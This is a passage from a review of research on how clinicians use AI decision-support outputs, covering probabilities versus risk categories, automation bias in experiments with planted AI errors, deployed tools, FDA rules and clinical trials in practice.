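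Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call an AI's figures human-aligned if the share of ill patients never falls when the AI's figure rises, the doctor's own confidence rises, or both do. They prove that some monotone rule, under which a rise in either value never makes the doctor less likely to treat, is then as good as any other rule. If the figures are only approximately aligned, the best monotone rule falls short of the best possible rule by an amount at most proportional to the size of the violation.

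A developer can achieve alignment by calibrating the AI separately for each level of the doctor's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. In the example, of the 100 patients at 40%, the system would show 90% for the 30 who worry her and 19% for the 70 who don't. It would show 60% for everyone else. She could then treat everyone above 70% and make the right decision each time.

The paper's evidence from real decisions is weaker than its proofs. It compares four tasks in which people worked with an AI and suggests that they decided better when the AI's confidence was more closely aligned with their own. But the tasks may have differed in other ways that affected the results.

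This remedy requires the doctor to enter her own view before the AI displays a figure, and the AI uses that view as an input. This creates a new risk of double counting. The 90% already includes her worry, so if she raises it further because the patient looks ill, she counts that worry twice.

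## What happens when the displayed value or category is wrong

A calibrated 62% probability of disease can be right for a group of patients and still point to the wrong answer for the 38 in 100 who don't have the disease. Most experiments on AI errors judge an output only by whether it points to the right answer for the individual patient. Some researchers alter outputs to make them wrong, and others pick cases on which a real system failed.

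### Wrong categories

Radiologists grade mammograms on a standard scale called BI-RADS. Categories 1 and 2 mean no sign of cancer, category 3 usually leads to an early repeat scan, and categories 4 and 5 usually lead to a biopsy. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

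| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists were also the most inclined to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice could mean a needless biopsy.

These effects are among the largest in the field, but the table compares wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with reading without AI. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points and the right ones raised it by 20. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which also gave them good reason to trust the system. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez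 (2026) treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses and says they don't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

Dratsch has suggested showing the probability of each output as a safeguard, according to the RSNA. The experiment didn't test this, because every radiologist saw a category.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a later study with subtler errors, published in 2026 by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms three times: without AI, with an AI's category, and with the category and a heatmap. The researchers moved 30% of the AI's categories by one step without telling the radiologists.

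When radiologists saw the altered category before making their own reading, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they saw it afterwards, they gave up a correct reading for it in 61 of 180 (33.9%). The first figure probably overstates the AI's influence more than the second does, because some radiologists would have chosen the neighbouring category anyway. Radiologists working alone misread 14% of the mammograms whose AI category the researchers hadn't altered.

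With heatmaps, both rates fell to about 17%. However, the radiologists saw the heatmaps in the last of three rounds, after reading the same mammograms twice, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

### Marks, and places without a mark

Software that marks suspicious areas can mark a harmless one or leave a cancer unmarked. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested both errors using real mistakes made by a commercial system. Ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms without the AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of the 60 and raised a false alarm in another 14.

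For cancers the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. For the AI's false alarms, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the wrong marks seem to have done no harm.

The display may help to explain this. The software marked every area that it scored at 10 or more out of 100, and showed the score. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces a normal mammogram on which the software had marked three areas, two with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it when reading alone, but only two did so with the AI. A score of 35 may have reassured them that an area they had worried about was probably harmless. Areas scoring below 10 had neither a mark nor a number, so readers knew only their category and could not tell a 9 from a 0.

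A simpler explanation is that the readers called back fewer women in the second round for some reason unrelated to the scores, which would also have made them miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. No group saw marks without scores, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The readers also had little experience of using AI (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*).

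Eye tracking showed that readers searched slightly less when the AI had missed a cancer (0.44 fixations per second, compared with 0.47 without the AI). The researchers recommend that developers reduce missed cancers without adding marks, because readers took longer over mammograms with many marks (34 seconds with four or more, compared with 25 seconds with none). These aims conflict if the model stays the same, because lowering its cut-off catches more cancers only by marking more areas.

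Less experienced readers follow false marks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, with and without an AI. The AI had marked a harmless feature on some scans. Inexperienced readers called 63.3% of these scans unremarkable without the AI and 23.3% with it, while very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, but the pattern is plausible because an expert can recognise a marked feature as harmless. When the AI misses an aneurysm, she has no mark prompting her to look there.

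### Wrong numbers

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) showed 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortage of oxygen or build-up of carbon dioxide in the blood. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) each were to be the cause. An AI model also scored each disease. For some patients this was an ordinary model, and for others it was one that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

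Without the AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points (95% interval 7.2 to 15.5). Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the chest X-ray, which could have revealed the bias by highlighting irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of older patients. Their accuracy with the biased models still fell by 9.1 points. The 2.3-point difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, which makes the large benefit of heatmaps in Milan look less certain.

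A study from Ankara comes closer to a numerical version of Dratsch's experiment. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with a line such as "AI estimated malignancy risk: 20%" and a short interpretation. Every trainee saw either a right or a wrong version of each case, and the wrong percentages differed from the right ones by 33 to 80 points.

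| Correct decisions about what to do next | Right percentage | Wrong percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees in years 1 to 3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Trainees in years 4 and 5 | 90.7% | 89.3% |

For malignant cases, the junior trainees' accuracy fell from 92% to 48%, so seeing an exact figure didn't protect them. The drop can't be attributed to the figure alone, because the interpretation beside it supported the same wrong answer.

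The trainees also rated their confidence in each AI estimate from 1 to 5. When an estimate was wrong, the senior trainees' median rating was 1 and the junior trainees' was 3. The juniors gave correct estimates a median of 4, so they did notice that something was odd about the wrong ones, but many acted on them anyway. Across both groups, when trainees chose the right BI-RADS group despite a wrong estimate, they still followed the AI to the wrong next step about a fifth of the time.

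### A score that always has its cut-off at 50

In a follow-up, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether it helps to hide doubtful outputs, a strategy called selective prediction. They recruited 259 clinicians and used the same three diseases, each with a score from 0 to 100. These scores were not probabilities, and how the researchers produced them affects what the experiment can show about numbers.

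The model's raw output ran from 0 to 1. For each disease, the researchers set the cut-off so that the share of patients above it matched the share in their data who had the disease (31% for pneumonia, 22% for heart failure and 8% for COPD). They then rescaled outputs below the cut-off to between 0 and 50, and those above it to between 51 and 100. Clinicians learned that a score of 50 or more meant a positive result, and the ends of the scale were labelled "unlikely" and "likely".

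Suppose that the cut-off for COPD was a raw output of 0.20 and that the researchers stretched each side evenly.

| Raw output | Score on the screen |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 25 |
| 0.18 | 45 |
| 0.22 | 52 |
| 0.60 | 75 |

A displayed score of 75 means that the output is above the cut-off of 50 and about halfway from there to the maximum, not that the patient has a 75% chance of COPD. The instructions invited clinicians to look only at whether a score was above or below 50, and a clinician who did so would have been using a two-level display. The number was therefore partly a category, and the experiment can't show how clinicians respond to a wrong probability.

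The cut-off was also unrelated to the treatment threshold. If as many patients test positive as have the disease, there are as many false alarms as missed cases, regardless of how much harm each does. Jabbour and her co-authors point out that in respiratory failure, failing to treat may be worse than treating needlessly.

Each clinician judged three patients alone and then six with the AI. Three of the six had at least one score that was usually wrong. One group saw these scores, while the other saw a message that the model "defers to you" instead. Clinicians first had to acknowledge that this message gave no hint about whether the patient had the disease. The next table covers only the decisions for which the score was usually wrong.

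| | Clinicians alone | Score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without having the disease | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Had the disease but not treated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores prevented the increase in unnecessary treatment but none of the increase in missed treatment. Clinicians seem to have read the message as a "no", despite what they had confirmed. Alternatively, Jabbour and colleagues suggest, diseases with a visible score may have come to mind more easily. A doctor who saw a score of 80 for heart failure and no score for pneumonia might not have gone on to consider pneumonia. In either case, the absence of a score affected decisions, much as unmarked areas did on the mammograms.

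Missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision support in their work, and by 2 points among those who had. Experience with such systems could explain the difference, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not test the difference for significance.

The experiment also gave selective prediction an advantage it could not have in a hospital, because the researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which scores to hide. Real software would have to estimate which scores were doubtful. The simplest method would be to hide those near the cut-off, but clinicians would still see wrong scores that were far from it.

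### Why larger drops with categories prove little

The largest drop in accuracy comes from a study of categories, and the studies of numbers found smaller ones.

| Study and readers | Display | Comparison | Correct without the error | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced | Category | Correct AI | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced | Category | Correct AI | 82.3% | 45.5% |
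| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, junior | Percentage and interpretation | Correct AI | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, senior | Percentage and interpretation | Correct AI | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Jabbour and colleagues, 2023 | Scores | No AI | 73.0% | 61.7% |
| Jabbour and colleagues, 2025 | Scores with the cut-off at 50 | No AI | 62% | 50% |

Differences between readers could account for much of the difference between studies, so these results don't establish that categories cause more over-reliance. Everyone in each study saw the same display, yet the drop varied with experience by 23 points among Dratsch's radiologists and by about 31 among the Ankara trainees.

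The comparisons also use different baselines. Accuracy in Jabbour's first experiment dropped 11.3 points compared with no AI. The drop would be 14.2 points compared with the ordinary model, because that model had raised accuracy.

The number of errors also depends on how the task is scored. A radiologist who moves one step along the BI-RADS scale may turn a right answer into a wrong one, but a clinician can become much more suspicious of pneumonia and still make the right decision not to prescribe antibiotics. The same amount of influence would therefore produce more errors in the BI-RADS task.

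The studies also differed in how often the AI was wrong, which affects how quickly people learn to distrust it. The radiologists in Dratsch's study first saw ten correct suggestions and then saw wrong ones in 30% of cases, while half of the estimates in the Ankara study were wrong from the start. The size of the errors also matters. In the Milan study, where the errors were one step on the scale, radiologists followed about a third of the wrong categories. Results therefore vary about as much between studies that used the same kind of display as between studies that used different kinds.

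### Confident errors and errors near the cut-off

When the AI is wrong, a graded display shows whether its score was 95 or 52, whereas the label "high" is the same for both. Whether seeing this difference helps depends on the kind of error the AI makes.

In the invented table of 1,000 patients used earlier to compare two labels with four bands, a doctor correctly puts each patient's chance of disease at 20%, so 800 are well. About 99 of the 800 score between 50 and 74, a false alarm near the cut-off, and about 28 score 75 or more, a confident false alarm. If the doctor updates correctly, the label "high" raises her estimate to 55% for both groups. The bands raise it to 38% for the first group and 77% for the second.

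| Her treatment threshold | Well patients treated with "high" or "low" | Well patients treated with four bands |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 127 | 28 |
| 60% | 0 | 28 |

At a threshold of 50%, showing the clinician the bands prevents 99 needless treatments, because she can see that the evidence is weak. At 60%, it causes 28, because she sees apparently strong evidence that the label had diluted. She is still right to act on it, since 93 ill patients also score 75 or more and she would treat none of them if she saw only the label. But an experiment that tested only wrong outputs would count each of the 28 as harm from the number.

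Most experiments with planted errors have tested confident errors. The wrong percentages in Ankara always fell in a different risk band from the right one, and the output of a biased model that gives everyone over 80 a high likelihood of pneumonia shows no sign of doubt. The same is true of the faulty probabilities that Tschandl and colleagues showed to people judging skin spots. These experiments show that an exact value can mislead clinicians badly, but they leave out errors near the cut-off, which an exact value would be most likely to expose, so none of them compared the two kinds of error in the same display.

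### Wrong advice with and without an instruction

One experiment did place its errors in doubtful cases. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, designed a display for teams treating badly injured children. They showed 35 doctors and other clinicians 12 simulated emergencies and gave them about two minutes for each. The clinicians had to decide, among other things, whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In each case they had either no AI, a display that summarised the findings and highlighted abnormal ones, or the same display followed by a risk prediction and a recommendation.

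A quarter of the recommendations were wrong, always for a treatment where the predicted risk was borderline. Even so, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the recommendation as without any AI (95% interval 1.2 to 2.7). The summary alone brought no clear improvement. But the difference between the two displays was not statistically significant (odds ratio 1.44, interval 0.96 to 2.14), so we can't conclude from this experiment that the recommendation itself helped.

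Wrong recommendations did little damage, and under-reliance was a larger problem than over-reliance. In 71 decisions, a wrong recommendation appeared while the clinician was still working on the case. The final answer was wrong in 34 of these, but in 26 of the 34 the clinician had chosen it before seeing the recommendation. In the other eight, two clinicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and six gave a wrong first answer after seeing the recommendation. Right recommendations led clinicians to correct 15 wrong answers, but they left 51 others unchanged.

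Clinicians may have taken the borderline risk prediction as a sign that a recommendation was doubtful. But the recommendation also came late, after many had made up their minds, and in about a third of decisions they had moved on before it appeared. The risk prediction and the recommendation always came together, so their effects can't be separated.

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, isolated the instruction better. They asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to respond to eight calls to an invented crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants could send medical help or call the police, but were told to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the description called him white or African-American,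 and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

Some participants received advice from a language model that the researchers had trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. One group received the advice as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), and another as a description ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). Both displays had two levels and no number.

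Without AI, the clinicians showed no clear bias. With the biased instruction, their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for others. With the biased flag, neither difference was significant. The next table shows how much an instruction to call the police, or a flag, multiplied the clinicians' odds of calling them.

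| Model | Instruction | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Biased | 2.82 | 0.87 |

The clinicians followed the instruction about equally often whether or not the model was biased. They followed the flag to some extent when the model was unbiased, but not at all when it was biased. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians found the biased model unreasonable because it recommended calling the police so often, and that they felt freer to ignore a flag than an instruction.

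This is good evidence that wording can change reliance when the underlying category stays the same. But the flag also weakened the influence of the unbiased model, so a hospital that replaced instructions with flags might lose some of the benefit of good advice. The displays also differed when the model favoured medical help, because the first group saw a recommendation to send it while the second saw no flag. Because the calls had no agreed right answers, the experiment measured unfairness between groups, not accuracy.

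The researchers compare their flags to risk scores, which also describe a danger without telling anyone what to do. They didn't test a score on its own, though it is reasonable to expect one to influence clinicians less than an instruction would. The result also doesn't favour scores over categories, because the flag that clinicians resisted was itself a category.

### When outcomes contradict the label

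A clinician who uses a system for months could in principle discover its errors from her patients' outcomes. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with physicians recruited online, who each treated 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients "highly sensitive" to a new drug and half "lowly sensitive". The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

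The labels had no bearing on recovery in either experiment. In the first, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100, where the correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

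| | "Highly sensitive" | "Lowly sensitive" |
|---|---|---|
| **Effective drug:** share treated | 89% | 56% |
| Rating (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| **Useless drug:** share treated | 78% | 37% |
| Rating (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians followed the labels and still believed them after 60 patients. In the first experiment, many patients labelled "lowly sensitive" therefore went without a drug that worked. The physicians' views of the AI's reliability made no significant difference to how often they gave the drug.

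Acting on the label also made it harder to disprove. A physician who treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients left only about three of the 30 untreated, too few to show how such patients fare without the drug. She also saw about 19 treated patients recover in that group and about 12 in the other. The recovery rate was the same, but someone who remembered the number of recoveries rather than the rate would have thought the label was right.

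The physicians' trust was partly reasonable. They knew nothing about the disease or the drug, and nobody had told them that the AI might be unreliable. Vinas and colleagues also acknowledge that doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Even so, the screen showed the treated patients' recovery rates, which contradicted the labels.

No group saw a number, so it is unknown whether one would have made the error easier to find. The physicians could at least have compared a predicted recovery rate with the results, which they could not do with "highly sensitive". If the AI had predicted that 90% of one group of patients and 40% of the other would recover with the drug, a physician who counted would have found 70% in both.

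## What deployed systems show, and trials of them in practice

In the experiments described so far, clinicians' answers had almost no effect on real patients' care. But clinicians already use many AI systems to treat patients, and a few research teams have measured the effects.

### What the screens show

In *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Gray, Page and colleagues reviewed 130 tools that learn from data, nearly all meant for clinicians. They counted a tool as deployed if clinicians used it, researchers had tested it in practice, or its makers had released it to the public. Their figures therefore describe published tools up to March 2024, not how often clinicians see each kind of display.

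| Output | Tools |
|---|---|
| Number only | 63 |
| Category only | 31 |
| Number and category | 33 |
| Something else, or unclear | 3 |

The number was a probability in 71 tools, and the category was a risk level such as "low" or "high" in 51. Roughly equal numbers of tools showed a category alone and a category with a number. The experiments that added a number to a verdict are therefore relevant to about a quarter of these tools, and their results were mostly discouraging.

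Only 35 papers explained how the tool turned its output into a category, and 17 of those used an arbitrary cut-off. One tool labelled a probability below 0.5 as low risk, 0.5 to 0.75 as medium and above 0.75 as high, regardless of what a doctor would do at each level.

Another 11 papers used the cut-off that gave the best value of a statistic such as Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The index weights sensitivity and specificity equally, so if one patient in ten is ill, a missed case counts nine times as much as a false alarm, whatever the disease or treatment.

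The label can also seem inconsistent with the number beside it. Gray and colleagues entered the details of a 54-year-old woman into a public tool for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The tool displayed "30.9%" and "low risk". A chance of almost one in three may not seem low to her doctor. The percentage was also unclear, because it could mean that 31% of similar patients have the disorder, that she has it on 31% of nights, or that she has it for 31% of the time she is asleep.

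Ninety of the 130 tools expressed uncertainty, but 68 of them did so only by giving a probability. Only a few added a range to show how well the data supported it. Six used wording such as "10 out of 100", which many people find easier to understand than a percentage.

Gray and colleagues describe how tools use colour but do not report how many use it. One surgical calculator showed above-average risk in red, average risk in yellow and low risk in green. Another tool used a greener colour when its estimate had a smaller error. A doctor who used both could mistake a precise estimate of high risk for a low risk.

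Developers seem to have tested few of these choices. For 96 of the tools, researchers reported the area under the curve, which measures only how well a tool ranks patients. Gray and colleagues found only one tool for which researchers had tested how stating uncertainty affected decisions. That tool expressed uncertainty with an "unsure" output.

### Rules on outputs

American law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device, but the FDA interpreted this exemption narrowly in its 2022 guidance. It said that software is a device if it gives a risk score or probability for a particular disease, just as it would be if it gave a diagnosis or an instruction to treat. One of its reasons was automation bias, which it considered more likely when software gives a single answer instead of a list of options, or when the clinician has little time. This reasoning doesn't favour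 "62%" over "high risk", since both are single answers about one disease.

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its position, saying it did not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The software must still meet the other conditions for exemption, including that clinicians can review the basis for the recommendation. The change makes it easier for developers to attach an instruction to an output, so the effect of adding one matters more.

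Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, set out CONSORT-AI, a checklist of what researchers should report in randomised trials of AI, including the system's outputs, how people interact with it, and its errors. The glossary lists a classification, a probability and a heatmap as different forms of output. A trial can follow the checklist and still test only one display, because the checklist covers reporting and not design.

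### A predicted risk without a recommendation

Anaesthetists in Utrecht, the Netherlands, provided the closest thing to a comparison of displays in routine care. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) describes two studies of the same model, which predicts whether a patient will feel sick or vomit after an operation. The model uses seven facts, including age, sex, smoking and the type of anaesthetic, and ranks patients only moderately well, with an area under the curve of 0.68.

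In the first study, from 2006 to 2007, the researchers randomly assigned 79 anaesthetists either to see each patient's predicted risk or to work as usual. They randomised doctors instead of patients because a doctor who saw some patients' risks might learn to estimate the others'. Anaesthetists in the first group saw the risk as a percentage on screen throughout the operation and decided for themselves how many preventive measures to use. They could give up to three drugs and choose an anaesthetic that causes less nausea. The analysis covered 57 anaesthetists and 11,613 patients.

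The next table gives the average number of preventive measures per patient, calculated from the trial's counts, and the share of patients who had nausea, vomited or needed a drug for either within 24 hours.

| Predicted risk | Measures, usual care | Measures, risk shown | Nausea, usual care | Nausea, risk shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–18% | 0.26 | 0.20 | 18% | 20% |
| 37–42% | 0.64 | 0.74 | 45% | 43% |
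| 59–81% | 1.02 | 1.51 | 69% | 68% |
| All patients | 0.66 | 0.75 | 43% | 41% |

The anaesthetists' use of the number was largely consistent with the statistical case for exact values. They gave more anti-nausea drugs to high-risk patients and slightly fewer to low-risk patients, and the amount rose gradually with risk, with no jump at any particular percentage. But this did not clearly reduce nausea (odds ratio 0.97, 95% interval 0.87 to 1.10).

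One reason is that prescribing changed too little. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall in nausea of 10 percentage points, assuming that each measure prevents a quarter of cases. On that assumption, the extra measures would have lowered nausea by about 2 points, too little for the trial to detect. Even in the highest-risk tenth of patients, only about one in ten received more than two measures when the anaesthetist saw the risk.

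That can't be the whole explanation, because the highest-risk patients received half a measure more on average and had almost as much nausea as those in usual care. The drugs may work less well in ordinary patients than in the selected groups in earlier trials. Anaesthetists in the comparison group already gave more to higher-risk patients, so the model had less to add.

### The same risk with a recommendation

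The researchers then returned the model to the same department, with treatment advice added beside the percentage. *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* (2015) compared 1,483 patients before and after this change. Anaesthetists gave 0.5 more preventive drugs to patients at greater risk (95% interval 0.4 to 0.6), and the odds ratio for nausea was 0.60 (0.43 to 0.83). If 43% of patients would otherwise have had nausea, as in the first trial's comparison group, this odds ratio means a fall to about 31%. Among high-risk patients the odds ratio was 0.45.

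Kappen and colleagues conclude that a recommendation affects doctors' decisions and patients' outcomes more than a probability alone. This is plausible, especially as the effect was largest in the patients whose treatment changed most. But the second study was not randomised, so other changes in the department between the two periods could have contributed. For example, 34 of the 42 senior anaesthetists in the second study had taken part in the first trial and had since learned its results. Doctors who knew that their extra prescribing had not reduced nausea might have prescribed more even without the advice.

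In the first trial, the highest-risk tenth of patients received about half a measure more, a rise similar to that in the second study, but their nausea barely changed. The groups aren't identical, and the second study included only patients who stayed in hospital. Still, if a similar amount of extra treatment had such different effects, the recommendation may not account for all of the improvement in the second study.

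Both versions displayed the percentage, and one added an instruction. The two studies therefore can't show whether a category would have worked better than either version.

### Why a bare percentage was hard to use

After the first trial, the researchers interviewed eight of the anaesthetists and surveyed all 57. Kappen, van Loon and colleagues (2016) report in *Barriers and facilitators perceived by physicians when using prediction models in practice* that those who had seen the percentages said they used them but couldn't explain how. Most anaesthetists made these decisions intuitively. One described forming an overall view of the patient without "actually calculating the risk". Many also saw nausea as a side effect less important than serious complications, so they had little reason to spend time on it.

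The percentage also covered only part of the decision. The model estimated the risk of nausea, but anaesthetists still had to weigh each drug's benefit against its harms, such as a disturbed heart rhythm or raised blood sugar. Some also considered facts the model left out, such as whether the patient would need opioids after the operation.

Doctors who had seen the percentages expected they would usually follow a recommendation if the screen gave one, while those who hadn't seen them thought a recommendation would add little. Eight interviews are at most weak evidence, but they suggest that doctors may not know which display they need until they have tried to use one.

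Kappen and colleagues expect probabilities shown by themselves to work better where clinicians already reason with probabilities, and they recommend finding out how the intended users make decisions before choosing a display.

### Advice that clinicians declined

The CLOT trial shows that clinicians don't always take the action attached to a category. *Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children* (Walker, French and colleagues, 2023) reports the trial, which tested a model that predicts blood clots in children in hospital. The researchers randomly assigned 17,427 admissions at a children's hospital in Nashville, Tennessee, to either the model or usual care.

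The model recalculated each child's risk every day. If the risk reached 2.5% in a child assigned to the model, a specialist in blood disorders read the child's notes on the next working day and decided whether a preventive blood thinner was suitable. If it was, the specialist phoned or visited the treating team to recommend it. The team learned that the child was at elevated risk but did not see the probability, so in effect they received a two-level category rather than an exact value.

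The specialists recommended a blood thinner for 287 children, and the teams started one for 74 of them (25.8%). Clots were more common with the model (77 of 8,717 admissions) than without it (58 of 8,710), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

The teams' reluctance may have been sound judgement rather than under-reliance. Among children in usual care whose risk had reached the cut-off, 5.4% developed a clot, so if all of them had been given a blood thinner, about 95 in 100 would not have needed it. The teams often had specific reasons to decline, such as that the child was about to go home or that staff would soon remove the tube in a large vein that was raising the child's risk. A doctor who worries about bleeding may reasonably want a risk higher than 2.5% before treating.

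The low uptake doesn't explain most of the disappointing result either. Only nine of the 77 clots occurred in children whose teams had declined the advice, so perfect compliance could have prevented nine at most. Another 55 occurred in children whose risk had reached the cut-off but for whom nobody recommended treatment. The specialists had judged some of these children unsuitable, often because of bleeding risk or upcoming surgery. They had not reviewed others because they didn't work at weekends or on holidays.

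A child with a 2.6% risk and a child with a 14% risk produced the same kind of call, and the teams might have responded differently if they had seen the percentage. It could have persuaded them to treat more of the children at highest risk, or reassured them that most of the others could safely go without treatment. The trial had no group that could test either possibility.

### Predictions that increased agreement

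*Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024) reports a trial called ORACLE, which measured clinicians' judgement rather than treatment. Eighty-nine anaesthetists and nurse anaesthetists remotely reviewed the electronic records of 5,071 patients having surgery. They estimated each patient's risk of dying within 30 days and of developing acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, within a week. According to *Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement*, the researchers randomly decided for each review whether the clinician could see the model's predictions.

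The next table gives their agreement with the model, measured by weighted kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), and the area under the curve for their own predictions.

| Outcome and measure | Without predictions | With predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Death: agreement with the model | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Death: area under the curve | 0.780 | 0.793 |
| Kidney injury: agreement with the model | 0.54 | 0.79 |
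| Kidney injury: area under the curve | 0.688 | 0.734 |

Clinicians' predictions moved clearly towards the model's, but neither gain in accuracy was statistically significant. The trial gives little evidence either way for predictions of death, because only 98 patients died and the interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −0.070 to 0.097. For kidney injury, the interval runs from −0.003 to 0.091, so a useful improvement is more likely than not.

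Researchers would have called the predictions a success if they had measured only agreement. ORACLE compared the predictions only with no predictions, so it can't show how a label would compare.

### What happens at round numbers

Doctors given an exact value may still treat it as a category. In 2025, researchers looked for signs of this in the records of pneumonia patients and in three decades of intensive care data. They estimated how the risk of death changed with each measurement, such as a blood test result, while allowing for the others. If doctors responded only to a patient's need, the curve of risk against a measurement should usually be smooth. If they start a treatment at a particular number, patients just above it may do better than those just below it, and the curve will jump or dip there.

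The curves had several such irregularities. In recent intensive care data, the risk of death peaked at a creatinine level of about 3 to 5 mg/dL and fell at higher levels. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, so a higher level should mean a higher risk. Treatment records showed that the use of continuous dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood, rose sharply at 3 and again at 6 mg/dL. Patients with the highest levels were probably at lower risk because they received more treatment.

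Sodium showed a similar pattern. The risk rose outside the healthy range of 135 to 145 mEq/L but fell again above 150, where doctors gave more water and electrolytes. Earlier data also had jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60. These became smoother in later patients, although an increase at 80 remained. The smoothing could mean that doctors came to rely less on single cut-offs and more on several facts together.

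These data are observational, so the researchers can't be certain that treatment caused each dip, and few patients have extreme values. But the match between the creatinine curve and the use of dialysis is hard to explain otherwise. It suggests that doctors dichotomise even when they have a precise laboratory result. They apply a cut-off from a guideline or from habit, which can lose the same information as a cut-off in the software.

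Doctors might apply their own cut-off to an AI's percentage, for instance by acting at 50% but not at 49%. The Utrecht anaesthetists showed no sign of this as a group, since their prescribing rose steadily with the predicted risk. But the average would also rise smoothly if each of the 31 doctors had a different cut-off.

In the same records, pneumonia patients with asthma had 20% lower odds of death than those without, presumably because doctors treated them more intensively. A model trained on these records would predict a low risk for a patient with asthma, and that prediction could be perfectly calibrated for patients who receive the intensive treatment. A doctor who treated the patient less intensively because of the prediction would put the patient in danger, whether the screen showed "4%" or "low".

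### Preset thresholds and actions in primary care

The most recent evidence from practice seems at first to favour categories. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies in which GPs, physiotherapists and other primary care staff used AI with real patients. Benefits were more consistent in tasks such as screening and referral, where the thresholds and resulting actions were set in advance.

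A randomised trial with 358 clinicians and more than 22,000 patients tested software that reads electrocardiograms for signs of a weakly pumping heart. The software classed each tracing as positive or negative. After a positive result, the clinician received an email advising them to consider an ultrasound scan of the heart, then weekly reminders if no action followed. Clinicians with the software diagnosed more cases and ordered more scans for high-risk patients, but the total number of scans did not rise significantly.

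Results were weaker where clinicians had to tailor treatment to the patient. In another randomised trial, software suggested treatments for muscle and joint pain based on similar earlier patients. Physiotherapists used a wider range of treatments, but patients had no less pain after 12 weeks. A third system gave doctors a child's risk of an asthma attack over the next year, with options for managing it. It reduced their workload but not the number of attacks.

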